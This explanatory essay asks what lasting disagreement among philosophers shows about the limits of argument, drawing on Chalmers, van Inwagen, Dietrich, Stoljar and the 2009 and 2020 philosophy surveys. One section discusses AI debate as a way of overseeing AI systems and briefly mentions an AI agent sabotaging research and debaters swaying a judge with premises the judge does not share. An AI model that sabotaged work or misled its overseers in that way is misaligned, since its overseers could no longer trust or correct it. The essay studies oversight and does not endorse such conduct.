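# Persistent disagreement in philosophy and what it shows about the limits of argument

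## The question and the background it needs

Philosophy is the study of very general questions about what exists, what people can know and how they ought to live. Philosophers work mostly by argument. They give reasons for their views, and other philosophers look for faults in those reasons. Some very able people have spent their working lives on this, in a written record that goes back to ancient Greece, yet philosophers still disagree about whether the mind is physical, whether anyone has free will, whether there is a god and what makes an act right. Physicists and mathematicians disagree too, but they tend to settle their questions and move on to new ones. This contrast has troubled philosophers for centuries. Since 2018 it has also had practical importance, because some AI researchers propose supervising powerful AI systems by having them argue with each other.

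In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill complained that philosophers had argued over the foundation of morality for more than two thousand years and were "still ranged under the same contending banners", no nearer to unanimity than when the young Socrates disputed with the old Protagoras. Mill recognized that disagreement about foundations does not always do harm. Mathematicians dispute the first principles of mathematics, but the theorems stand because nobody actually derives them from those principles. Mill compared such principles to the roots of a tree, which work equally well whether or not anyone digs them up. He thought morality was different because people act for the sake of ends, so a dispute about the ultimate end ought to unsettle all the rules that serve it.

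Philosophers were already worried about persistent disagreement in the eighteenth century. In the introduction to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observed that learned men held contrary opinions on everything, even the most trivial question. He blamed audiences for rewarding the wrong thing: "'tis not reason, which carries the prize, but eloquence". In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), Immanuel Kant found it almost ridiculous that every other science kept advancing while metaphysics, the study of reality at its most general, kept circling the same spot. He thought the field had no agreed standard for telling sound knowledge from shallow talk. As a remedy, Hume wanted to rebuild philosophy on an empirical science of human nature, while Kant wanted to establish first whether metaphysics is possible at all. John Stuart Mill later proposed grounding morality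 in happiness. Philosophers now disagree about these remedies too, including utilitarianism, the theory Mill defended.

### What a philosophical argument is

An argument has premises, which are the claims the arguer asks an audience to grant, and a conclusion, which the arguer reaches from them by one or more steps. Here is a short one about free will:

1. The past and the laws of nature together settle every choice a person makes.
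2. If the past and the laws of nature settle a choice, the person could not have chosen otherwise.
3. A person who could not have chosen otherwise did not choose freely.
4. Therefore nobody ever chooses freely.

Logicians call an argument valid when its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false. This argument is valid, but a valid argument can have false premises. A reader who is surer that people sometimes choose freely than that the premises are true can accept every step and conclude that at least one of the three premises is false. Libertarians about free will (the name has nothing to do with the political view) reject the first premise. Compatibilists, who hold that a choice can be free even if the past settled it, reject the second or the third. Both groups can do this without making a mistake in logic or saying anything absurd.

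In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) uses the term "premise deniability" for the fact that an opponent can usually reject some premise of a philosophical argument without giving up much. He calls an argument decisive if almost nobody in the field can reject its premises or steps without giving up a great deal. Mathematicians have many decisive arguments because they start from axioms that nearly all of them accept, and experimental scientists have them because they start from observations. Both definitions are sociological because they depend on what a community of experts will accept, so an argument can fail to be decisive even if all its premises are true.

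### Agreement, truth and checking

Complaints like Mill's are hard to assess without saying what would count as progress, and on which questions. Chalmers takes a field's big questions at a given time to be the ones its members would then name as big. In philosophy, these include how mind relates to body, how anyone knows about the external world, what the fundamental principles of morality are, whether there is a god, and whether people have free will. Chalmers expects that most philosophers could list about ten without much trouble and that their lists would overlap a good deal.

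Collective convergence is an increase over time in how far a whole field agrees on an answer. Agreement that existed from the beginning doesn't count, nor does agreement reached only within one school. Chalmers adds that anyone measuring convergence between 1909 and 2009 should use the questions that were big in 1909. Disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so a list of big questions drawn up in 2009 would show little agreement in any field.

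Agreement itself needs a measure. Chalmers leaves the choice open but suggests Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement an investigator finds with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In a simplified case, a question has two possible answers. If people picked at random, about half of all pairs of respondents would disagree. A large field that splits evenly therefore scores 0, and a unanimous one scores 1. A field that splits nine to one has 18 per cent of its pairs in disagreement and scores 1 − 0.18/0.5, or 0.64. A split of six to four scores only 0.04. A measure of this kind counts a modest majority as almost no agreement, so a survey that finds some philosophical view is "the leading one" may have found little agreement.

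A field converges to the truth only if it comes to agree on the correct answer. Tallis (2016), in *The 'P' Word*, gives a possible example of convergence on a wrong answer. Most philosophers accept physicalism, roughly the view that everything about the mind is physical, but Tallis and Chalmers both think it is probably false. If they are right, growing agreement on physicalism moves the field away from the truth. Convergence to the truth also requires that the question have a correct answer, which some philosophers deny for ethics.

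A question is verifiable if proof, experiment or later events can check its answer. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog lists mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting as the standard verifiable domains and notes that philosophical questions generally fall outside them. Mill similarly held that questions of ultimate ends in ethics do not admit of direct proof, but he thought considerations could still lead a reasonable person to accept or reject an answer. Being unverifiable is different from being unknowable. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars which have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age, though no observation could check either belief. A verifiable question can also be beyond a particular person's ability to check,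 as when the proof is thousands of pages long and the reader cannot follow it.

### Chalmers's three questions

Chalmers divides the topic into three questions. The Existence Question is whether there is progress in philosophy. The Comparison Question is whether there is as much progress in philosophy as in science. The Explanation Question is why there isn't more.

In Chalmers's experience, most of the debate about progress in philosophy is over whether there is any. Pessimists say there is none, and optimists answer with examples. Chalmers thinks the optimists plainly win this debate, but that it is the wrong one to have. The interesting claim is that philosophy has not seen large collective convergence to the truth on its big questions, where "large" means as much as the hard sciences have seen on their own big questions over the same period. Chalmers counts mathematics, physics, chemistry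 and biology as the hard sciences, and leaves out psychology and the social sciences, which may not have done so well either. Philosophers could have learned a great deal and still have converged much less than chemists.

How troubling the comparative claim is depends on whether philosophy is judged by the standards of science or of literature. Tallis points out that nobody minds if the latest Nobel laureate in literature falls short of Shakespeare, while a physicist who had not got past Galileo would be ridiculed. A person who thinks of philosophy as more like literature will find the claim true but not very troubling. It is more troubling for those who went into philosophy to find out, say, whether they have free will, and Chalmers suspects that this describes most philosophers.

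The Explanation Question assumes that philosophy makes little or no progress. It is also the question most relevant to AI, because we cannot tell whether AI systems would share human philosophers' lack of progress without some idea of what causes it.

### AI debate

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at the AI company OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot with unfamiliar controls do a backflip, but can recognise when the robot gets it right. The harder problem is judging answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Irving and colleagues want an equally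 capable system to point out these flaws, the original system to reply, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the judge can decide. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good but can have two copies of the program play the game out and then count the score. They hope debate would let people judge answers they would never have found themselves. This depends on what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie in such a contest than to refute a lie. Researchers are still developing the idea. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use it to outline an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage that research. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*,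 present it as one approach to "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

### From disagreement to argument, and from people to machines

The history of philosophy suggests a pessimistic argument about this proposal. Clever people have argued about the big questions for centuries without settling them, so argument cannot settle them, and so two clever machines arguing will not settle them either. This argument makes two separate inferences, and either could fail while the other holds.

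How much lasting disagreement shows about the limits of argument depends on the kind of limit. If the claim is only that arguments have not brought philosophers to agree, the disagreement itself is the evidence, and little inference is needed. Chalmers goes a little further and holds that a community whose experts seriously disagree cannot collectively know the answer, even if some of its members do. A discussion by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggests something much stronger, that under enough expert disagreement no individual knows the answer either. The difficulty is how one philosopher could be justified in trusting an argument that so many equally able colleagues reject. Chalmers is not convinced, and replies that any number of colleagues might deny that consciousness exists without undermining Chalmers's own knowledge of being conscious.

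Van Inwagen has also proposed a debate-like standard for success in philosophical argument. An argument succeeds if it would convince an initially undecided audience of ideal reasoners, with an ideal opponent there to answer it. An ideal reasoner is an imagined thinker who makes no errors and has unlimited time and memory. Van Inwagen suggests that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis has ever met this standard. Chalmers replies that actual disagreement comes nowhere near establishing this, because actual philosophers are too far from ideal. He seems right that disagreement among tired, busy and committed people is weak evidence about how ideal reasoners would judge the same arguments. But his reply doesn't show that ideal reasoners would agree.

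Extending conclusions about human argument to AI assumes that whatever obstructs human philosophers would also obstruct an AI system. Van Inwagen and the philosopher Colin McGinn think that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. If so, Chalmers notes, people might build more intelligent artificial beings, which might build still more intelligent ones, until some could find the answers. But if the obstacle is a lack of premises that everyone must grant, greater intelligence might only make arguers better at finding premises to deny. Bentham's Bulldog, who is generally hopeful about AI philosophy, allows that careful reflection may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, so a thinker who started with mistaken beliefs could stay wrong.

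A debate also has a judge, which a solitary AI philosopher does not need. Even if both debaters know the right answer to a moral question, the judge still has to recognise it. Irving and colleagues worry that the debaters may rely on premises they both accept but the judge does not. Hume's remark about eloquence also raises a worry about judges.

How much all this matters depends on what people ask the debaters. People can check whether a research agent has falsified a result, and centuries of deadlock over free will are poor evidence about how an argument over laboratory records would go. But Irving and colleagues also want AI systems to learn complex human goals and preferences, which can raise questions of value like those Mill found still open after two thousand years. They grant that someone could trust debate to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog and still doubt it on complex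 moral questions.

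## The case that philosophy has not converged on its big questions

The central thesis of Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* is that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions of philosophy. Nearly every word in that phrase makes the thesis more modest. For example, denying that philosophers have converged a lot is a weaker claim than denying that they have converged at all.

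The word "large" in the thesis means large compared with convergence in the hard sciences over the same period. Support for a philosophical view could grow from 50 to 70 per cent and still not count as large convergence if agreement among chemists grew from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. Chalmers grants that, if the views that gained support are true, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers were right about the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809.

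"Collective" allows that a single philosopher or school may have found the right answers without convincing the rest of the field. On his more optimistic days, Chalmers can convince himself that he is such a philosopher. "Big" excludes smaller results, on which philosophers agree more, and refers to the questions that were considered big at the start of the period. Chalmers does not insist on a particular period and thinks averaging over many might be best.

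Chalmers specifies convergence "to the truth" because a field can unite behind a mistake. He measures convergence by the growth in support for whichever answer leads at the end of the period. Suppose that 90 per cent of philosophers in 1809 believed in God and 10 per cent did not, and that by 2009 only 17 per cent believed and 83 per cent did not. Philosophers would agree with one another slightly less than before, but the 73-point growth in support for atheism would still count as convergence. Chalmers thinks there has been major convergence towards atheism, and notes that theists will call it regress.

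### A two-premise argument

The argument for the thesis is short:

1. Philosophers have not converged on their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
2. If philosophers have converged less than scientists, they have also converged less on correct answers.
3. Therefore philosophers have converged less on correct answers.

Chalmers calls the first premise empirical and the second a bridging premise. The bridging premise can be false, even though convergence to the truth is a kind of convergence, because one field can converge less than another overall but more on the truth. If support for a false theory in physics rose from 40 to 95 per cent, while support for a true theory in philosophy rose from 50 to 60, philosophers would have converged much less than physicists. But they would have moved ten points toward the truth while physicists moved away from it.

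The premise therefore requires some trust in science, though Chalmers thinks it is enough that agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be correct as agreement among philosophers. A critic could reply that most scientific theories turn out to be false, so scientists mostly converge on falsehoods. Chalmers answers that this is less of a problem if the questions offer a few broad choices. Later physicists have replaced every early model of the atom, but the people who said that matter is made of atoms were still right. If the questions are open-ended, an investigator could instead give partial credit for answers close to the truth. Few people who accept the first premise will want to reject the conclusion by arguing that science has done worse than philosophy at finding truth, so the argument depends mostly on the first premise.

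### What philosophers said in 2009 and 2020

The best evidence for the first premise comes from surveys. In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to take a survey, and 931 (47.2 per cent) completed it (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2013). Each of the thirty questions had two to four named answers. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or choose another reply, such as accepting both answers, being undecided, or finding the question too unclear. The main figures combine accepting and leaning.

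Only one view, that there is an external world and people can know about it, had more than 80 per cent support. Three more had over 70 per cent: atheism, scientific realism (roughly, that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is) and the view that people can know some things without relying on experience. Another three had over 60 per cent. On the remaining 23 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60 per cent.

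Many of the thirty questions are recent or technical, such as whether a name has a meaning beyond the thing it names. Chalmers gives eight as examples of questions that were already big in the past. On six of those, no answer reached 60 per cent.

The same two philosophers ran a second survey in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers in a wider range of countries and departments, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. They kept the thirty original questions and added seventy. To measure change, they separately analysed 100 departments chosen much as in 2009. In these departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27 per cent) replied. The table gives the results for the eight older questions, and its 2020 figures come only from these departments. The last two columns give the chance, calculated from the survey figures, that two randomly chosen respondents agree, leaving out everyone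 who gave an "other" answer.

| Question | Leading answer in 2009 | Support, 2009 | Support, 2020 | Chance two agree, 2009 | Chance two agree, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and is knowable | 81.6% | 83.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.1% | 62.8% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
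| Status of morality | Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4% | 59.9% | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Nature of philosophy | Naturalism (roughly, philosophy is continuous with science) | 49.8% | 43.2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Source of knowledge | Empiricism (mainly experience) | 35.0% | 33.0% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| What makes acts right | Deontology (duties that do not depend only on outcomes) | 25.9% | 22.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

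On the question of the external world, 81.6 per cent of respondents in 2009 chose the leading answer, 4.8 per cent chose scepticism (that nobody can know about the external world) and 4.3 per cent chose idealism (roughly, that reality is fundamentally mental). Without the "other" answers, the shares become 0.900, 0.053 and 0.047. The probability that two random respondents chose the same answer is the sum of the squares of these shares, which is 0.81.

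Asked what makes acts right, 25.9 per cent of the professional philosophers surveyed chose deontology, 23.6 per cent consequentialism (that only outcomes matter) and 18.2 per cent virtue ethics (which starts from good character). By the same calculation, the probability that two philosophers who chose one of these theories agree with each other is 0.34. It would be 0.33 if they had chosen among the three at random.

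The number 0.34 means something different on a question with two answers, where an even split already gives 0.50. Chalmers suggests using Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for this and weights disagreement by how far apart two answers are. It can therefore combine many questions with different numbers of answers into one score.

Agreement rose a little between 2009 and 2020 on five of the eight questions, most of all on free will, and hardly moved on the other three. This is weak evidence of convergence, because samples of this size can differ by two or three points through chance alone, the response rate in the comparable departments was much lower the second time, and eleven years is a short period. If agreement on free will kept rising at the rate in the table, philosophers would be unanimous in a little over a century. Nobody has good reason to expect that, but two surveys so close together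 cannot rule it out.

The organisers measured change by "swing", the change in an answer's lead over the average support for the answers to that question. The largest swing on any of the thirty shared questions was 7.5 points, against the view that the standard for counting as knowing something is the same in every context.

The organisers also compared the answers of people in the original target group who replied both times. The largest swing was 5.9 points, on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, with somewhat more people than before choosing not to divert it. Most swings were under two points. Support for physicalism fell from 61.1 to 59.3 per cent, and support for compatibilism rose from 60.8 to 62.0. The organisers take this to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views, but the support is limited because a swing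 is a net figure. If forty people had given up physicalism and forty others had taken it up, the swing would have been zero.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

Most of the respondents are analytic philosophers, whose tradition is now dominant in English-speaking departments. Bourget and Chalmers chose the 2009 departments partly for their strength in that tradition, and neither survey had questions drawn from non-Western philosophy. This bias probably weakens the argument less than it seems to, because it makes philosophers look more united than they are. In 2009, respondents who identified with the analytic tradition were more likely than others to accept a knowable external world, physicalism and atheism, which are the leading views on their questions. The broader 2020 group was also less united than the comparable departments: 52 per cent accepted physicalism, compared with 57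 per cent in those departments, and 67 per cent accepted atheism, compared with 74. The real gap is probably wider, since the broader figures leave out people who skipped the question, while the narrower ones count them as "other".

The fixed menu of answers is a more serious problem, and it can distort the results in both directions. It can show disagreement where there is little. In 2009, 38.8 per cent of the specialists rejected the choice between experience and reason as the main source of knowledge, for instance by accepting both answers or an intermediate view. In 2020, when respondents could more easily endorse several answers, about 15 per cent did so on the question of what makes acts right. These people may think that duties, outcomes and character all matter, and may disagree with each other very little. The calculation above leaves them out, which may make ethics look more divided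 than it is.

A short label can also hide disagreement. Nearly all philosophers reject scepticism about the external world, but Chalmers suspects that this near-consensus is misleading, because the harder question is arguably *how* anyone knows about that world. Philosophers have no agreed account of what is wrong with scepticism. When the 2020 survey asked which reply to it is strongest, no reply got more than 23 per cent. The two most popular were that believing in an external world is justified on practical grounds, and that an external world best explains people's experience.

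Agreement on atheism is weak in a different way, because most specialists in the philosophy of religion don't share it. In 2009, leaving out "other" answers, 87 per cent of non-specialists chose atheism, but only 21 per cent of these specialists did. Religious belief may lead people into the specialism, so the gap doesn't show that studying the arguments turns philosophers into theists. But the agreement is still unlike the consensus in chemistry, where the people who work on a question are the ones who agree about it. Specialists in ethics, however, are slightly more united than other philosophers, with about half favouring deontology.

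The surveys also provide little evidence about the past. To test the thesis as Chalmers defines it, someone would have had to ask philosophers in 1809 and 1909 which questions they considered big and how they answered them, and then put the same questions to their successors. The survey designers picked topics that analytic philosophers widely discuss now, so a question that philosophers had settled in 1850 would be unlikely to appear. Chalmers accepts that philosophers may have settled some big questions. They may now agree, for example, that all people are equal or that certain versions of idealism fail. But he replies that settled questions make up a smaller proportion of the big questions in philosophy than in the hard sciences.

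That reply is plausible, but it rests on an impression, and there is some reason to distrust philosophers' impressions of what other philosophers believe. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, they also asked them to predict the results, and the predictions were quite inaccurate. Philosophers may be no better at judging what philosophers believed in 1809.

*Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to the more optimistic philosopher Daniel Stoljar, points to controversies about the mind that have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century. This is useful evidence that those debates remain unsettled, but weaker evidence that philosophers have not converged, because a debate can continue in the same terms while one side shrinks from half the field to a tenth.

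No one has run matching surveys in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Chalmers predicts that they would show much more convergence, and for many questions this is hard to doubt. Some eminent scientists still questioned the existence of atoms around 1900, but chemists now agree that atoms exist. Scientists still have open questions, such as how life began and how to interpret quantum mechanics, but the thesis requires only that they have reached agreement on enough of the others.

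One could resist this conclusion by arguing that scientists may have agreed more from the start, so that their agreement has grown less than philosophers' has. Chalmers finds this implausible, partly because he favours a measure that gives extra weight to near-unanimity, as the simple two-answer version of alpha from the previous section does. On that version, a field that moves from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split gains 0.12, while one that moves from 90–10 to unanimity gains 0.36. The same ten-point change counts three times as much at the top of the scale, where the sciences tend to finish and philosophy does not. This choice of measure is reasonable, since unanimity is what people find impressive about science, but it favours the thesis.

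### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Without old surveys to draw on, Chalmers compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. The mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems in 1900. As of 2015, on Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of these and partly solved another seven. The other list comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and Chalmers thinks they have come close on almost none.

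Unlike the surveys, this comparison uses lists that date from the start of the period. But it is small, and each list reflects one person's choice. Hilbert chose problems for mathematicians to solve, while Russell was explaining to beginners what philosophers argue about. Mathematics also sets the highest standard for comparison, since a proof can end a dispute in a way that even a good experiment may not. Chalmers expects that physics, chemistry and biology would look similar, but doesn't count any problems there. Even so, the difference between ten and none is so large that somewhat different lists would probably not reverse it.

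Given the survey figures and the two lists, the first premise is very likely true. They don't show how large the gap is, and they can't show that it will last.

### Stronger claims: van Inwagen and Dietrich

Other philosophers draw much bleaker conclusions from the same record. In *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, Coliva and Doulas describe a common line of thought that infers from pervasive disagreement that philosophers have converged little on the truth, and therefore that philosophy has made little progress. Peter van Inwagen, who inspired Chalmers's thesis, takes this reasoning much further than Chalmers does.

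Van Inwagen writes in *Quam dilecta* that philosophers "do not agree about anything to speak of". In a later passage that Chalmers quotes, he calls disagreement in philosophy pervasive and "irresoluble". He admits that particle physicists disagree just as deeply at the frontier of their subject. But physics has a large body of settled theory and reliable measurement behind its frontier, whereas the cutting edge of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it". He thinks that if philosophers agree on anything, it is that some particular theory is wrong, such as the theory that knowledge is simply justified true belief.

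Nearly everyone agreed on some questions in the 2020 survey. For example, 95 per cent accepted that at least some adult humans are conscious, though philosophers probably didn't have to work to reach that agreement. But 24 per cent of those who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge chose justified true belief, though some of them may have read the label loosely. Justified true belief is the standard example of a theory that philosophers have refuted, and Chalmers lists its rejection among the smaller points on which there has been large convergence.

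*Persistent Philosophical Disagreement* (Daly 2016) collects van Inwagen's stronger statements. Van Inwagen says that metaphysics has no established facts to learn, except facts about what people have thought, and that the rest of philosophy is no better off. He also says that, so far as he knows, no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis has succeeded.

Van Inwagen counts an argument as successful if it would win over an undecided ideal audience. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* explains that he rejects a stricter standard, converting a determined opponent, because he doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could meet it. He reasons from the actual state of the field that if some well-known argument could win over the ideal audience, far more philosophers would probably accept its conclusion than now accept any substantive thesis. Chalmers rejects this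 inference from real philosophers to ideal ones.

Van Inwagen concludes that perhaps he ought to become a sceptic about nearly all philosophical questions. He reached his own views partly because of where he went to graduate school, who his colleagues were, and whom he happened to meet at a conference reception. Philosophers with different luck reached different views. Daly agrees that luck plays this role but rejects the sceptical conclusion. He points out that someone born in North Korea or in an Amish community would also have different beliefs about history, politics and science, so if this kind of luck undermines philosophical beliefs, it undermines almost all beliefs.

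This is a good reply to the argument as van Inwagen states it, but it may not remove the underlying worry. A person who grows up with false beliefs about chemistry can come across experiments that correct them. But if philosophical arguments seldom force anyone to change sides, a philosopher's views may always depend in part on the luck of their early influences.

Dietrich (2011) takes the most extreme position in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*. He holds that philosophy is exactly the same now as at its beginning, apart from some modern vocabulary and logic. He imagines Aristotle visiting a present-day campus. In physics, cosmology and biology lectures, Aristotle learns that nearly everything he believed was wrong. In a metaphysics class, he immediately understands the professor and raises his hand to point out some mistakes. In an ethics class, he recognises virtue ethics and thinks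 the professor has missed some of its finer points.

Dietrich also notes that physicists teach relativity from modern textbooks rather than Einstein's 1905 papers, because they accept the theory and have found clearer ways to state it. Philosophers still pore over Frege and Wittgenstein. They consider both men's theories important but do not agree that they are true.

Aristotle's visit illustrates the gap between philosophy and science well, but it is less convincing as evidence that philosophers have made no progress at all, because how much he understands depends largely on which classes he attends. Dietrich concedes that modern metaphysicians use logics that Aristotle could not have imagined. Although Aristotle invented formal logic, a lecture on one of these systems might have left him as lost as he was in physics.

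Dietrich answers that new concepts are not progress unless they lead to true theories that philosophers widely accept. Dietrich also rejects the objection that philosophy has progressed because philosophers now know slavery is wrong, arguing that activists and politicians changed people's minds about slavery and philosophers followed. Explaining why slavery is wrong was philosophers' job, and they still cannot agree on an explanation.

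In both answers, the test of progress is agreement on a true theory. Chalmers uses a similar measure, but he treats it as one kind of progress among several and as a matter of degree, so a modest movement towards a true view counts as modest progress. Dietrich counts nothing as progress until the whole field is convinced.

Dietrich does not think philosophers are more stubborn than scientists. Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong. In Dietrich's account, scientists rarely convert their opponents either, and a science advances by convincing the next generation. If so, the small changes in the views of philosophers who answered the survey twice do not distinguish them from physicists. A younger generation as divided as the older one would distinguish them, and the surveys offer some evidence of this. Age predicted some views in 2009, but only weakly, and the arrival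 of younger staff by 2020 had not moved any of the eight older questions close to agreement.

Very few philosophers accept Dietrich's conclusion that philosophy makes no progress. In the 2020 survey, 4 per cent said there is none, 47 per cent a little and 42 per cent a lot. Dietrich's explanation is that philosophers could not bear to admit that the field that pays them never advances, and so suffer from something like anosognosia, a condition in which patients deny an obvious disability. This diagnosis is hard to argue with because any denial counts as another symptom, and for the same reason it adds nothing to the evidence for his conclusion.

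Dietrich also argues that philosophy cannot converge on its big questions. In Dietrich's view, every philosophical problem comes from a clash between points of view that make different answers look right, and nobody can get rid of the clash. Dietrich admits that this explanation is itself philosophy and so will not convince anyone who holds another. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks philosophers have not settled whether human beings can answer the big questions, which he counts as a big question itself, and he sees no strong reason at present to favour either answer.

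## The reply that many philosophical problems have been solved

Daniel Stoljar believes that philosophers have solved some of the most famous problems in their subject, and that many people, including many philosophers, haven't noticed. In *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* he argues that philosophers have solved reasonably many problems and that people should therefore expect them to solve reasonably many in the future. This view, which he calls reasonable optimism, doesn't promise an answer to every question or depend on any new method. Stoljar thinks the historical record supports it once people are clear about what a philosophical problem is and what it takes to solve one.

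Many philosophical problems are what Stoljar calls boundary problems. A boundary problem is an inconsistent triad, a set of three claims that all look plausible but cannot all be true. The first, the boundary thesis, sets a limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed. The second says that a certain thing would lie outside that limit if it existed, and the third says that it does exist. Solving the problem requires rejecting or modifying at least one of the claims.

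### Descartes on mind and matter

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argued for dualism, the view that the mind is something distinct from the physical world. He also held that matter is simply extension in space, so that geometry can describe everything essential about a physical thing. Stoljar sets out the problem this created as follows:

1. Every truth is either a truth about extension or a function of truths about extension, which means that those truths settle it.
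2. Truths about thought or consciousness, if there are any, are neither truths about extension nor a function of them.
3. There are truths about thought or consciousness, such as the truth that I am now thinking.

The boundary thesis here is materialism as Descartes understood it, which he rejected. His argument required understanding matter well enough to show that thought was no part of it. If matter is just extension, geometry provides that understanding.

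After Descartes died, philosophers and scientists came to believe that matter is something that fills space, which leaves open what that something is. Without a full understanding of matter, nobody can use Descartes's argument to show that thought doesn't depend on it. Stoljar is willing to grant that thought is not a function of extension, but it doesn't follow that thought is not a function of matter, or that thought is a basic feature of the world like space or time.

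Descartes and his successors gave up the boundary thesis, the claim that truths about extension settle everything. For Descartes, this meant giving up materialism. But if matter is more than extension, truths about extension don't settle even everything about rocks, so a materialist can reject the thesis too. Stoljar counts this as a solution because the three claims no longer pose a problem and Descartes's reason for dualism is gone. The solution shows only that one famous argument fails to settle whether the mind is physical, so materialism could still be false. Scientists also deserve part of the credit, which makes this a poor example of what philosophers can settle by argument alone.

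### Hume on induction

People who have seen only green emeralds infer that all emeralds are green. This kind of reasoning, from observed cases to unobserved ones, is called induction, and Stoljar reads Hume as arguing that it is never rational. The triad is:

1. Every reasonable belief about a contingent matter of fact (one that could have been otherwise) is either a perceptual belief or follows from perceptual beliefs by reasoning alone.
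2. Reasonable beliefs about the future, if there are any, are neither perceptual beliefs nor consequences of perceptual beliefs by reasoning alone.
3. There are reasonable beliefs about the future.

Stoljar's examples of reasonable beliefs about the future are that he will have dinner tonight and that he will not fly to the moon in ten minutes. On this reading, Hume kept the boundary thesis and concluded that no such belief is reasonable. Anyone who holds the boundary thesis is committed to deductivism, the doctrine that a premise justifies a conclusion only by entailing it. However many green emeralds we have seen, a blue one could turn up tomorrow, so a deductivist has to reject the inference that the next one will be green. Nearly all philosophers now reject deductivism instead. They think a premise can also justify a conclusion by making it sufficiently probable, and Stoljar concludes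 that Hume's problem is solved.

This example is less convincing than the one about Descartes. In the *Treatise*, Hume also considered whether probable reasoning could justify induction, and argued that such reasoning already presumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Someone can reject deductivism and still not know what justifies that presumption. Stoljar could treat this as a separate problem, but Hume raised it himself, so later philosophers didn't substitute it for the original.

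### Lasting topics and particular problems

One objection is that philosophers still argue about the mind and the body. Stoljar replies that they are working on the same topic as Descartes but on a different problem. Similarly, historians still study the fall of Rome, but people don't conclude that they have learned nothing about it, because historians now ask different questions.

In 1982, for example, the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical fact and still not know some facts about sensation, such as what it is like to see red. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. Jackson meant the kind of physical facts that modern physics, chemistry and biology describe, so pointing out that matter is more than extension does not answer him.

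In a review of *Philosophical Methodology*, by John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, Stoljar (2025) sorts philosophical questions into three levels. Topic questions, such as how the mental relates to the physical, mark out a subject. Big questions are particular problems about a topic, such as the mind-body problem as Descartes formulated it. Small questions come up along the way, such as whether Jackson's argument commits a certain logical fallacy. Stoljar thinks it uncontroversial that philosophers answer small questions and don't answer topic questions, so the dispute about progress concerns the big questions. Chalmers uses "big question" more broadly, and several of his examples, including how mind relates to body, look like topic questions in Stoljar's sense.

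Stoljar argues that philosophers make progress when they solve a problem, even if a successor always takes its place. If this didn't count as progress, he says, no field would make any. A historian who showed that the First World War caused the Second would immediately face the question of what caused the First, but would still have discovered something. He accepts that there would be a serious difficulty if the successor were only the old problem in new words, because the old problem would then be unsolved.

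Other critics, including van Inwagen, grant that philosophers have shown some theories to be wrong but regard this as merely negative progress. Stoljar points out that the only way to resolve an inconsistent triad is to give something up, so no solution can avoid rejecting something. Rejecting a limit also lets people recognise more things as true or reasonable. D. C. Stove compared rejecting deductivism to waking from a nightmare. Stoljar is right that any solution must be partly negative, but we learn much less from some rejections than from others. It is useful to know that matter is not just extension, but it would be far more useful to know what matter is.

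Stoljar thinks philosophers overlook such solutions because they expect a different kind. They expect a solution to the problem of consciousness, for example, to be a claim that consciousness is fundamental, that it reduces to something else or that it doesn't exist. A philosopher can reject a boundary thesis without making any of these claims.

### Questions about what something is

Philosophers also want to know what consciousness, knowledge or morality is, and such questions need not involve a conflict between three claims. Stoljar adapts an idea from David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Good information is correct, specific, well supported and new, and it tells the questioner what they want to know. Stoljar applies the same test to information about what things consist in, so philosophers make progress on what consciousness is if they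 can give better information about what it consists in than they could before.

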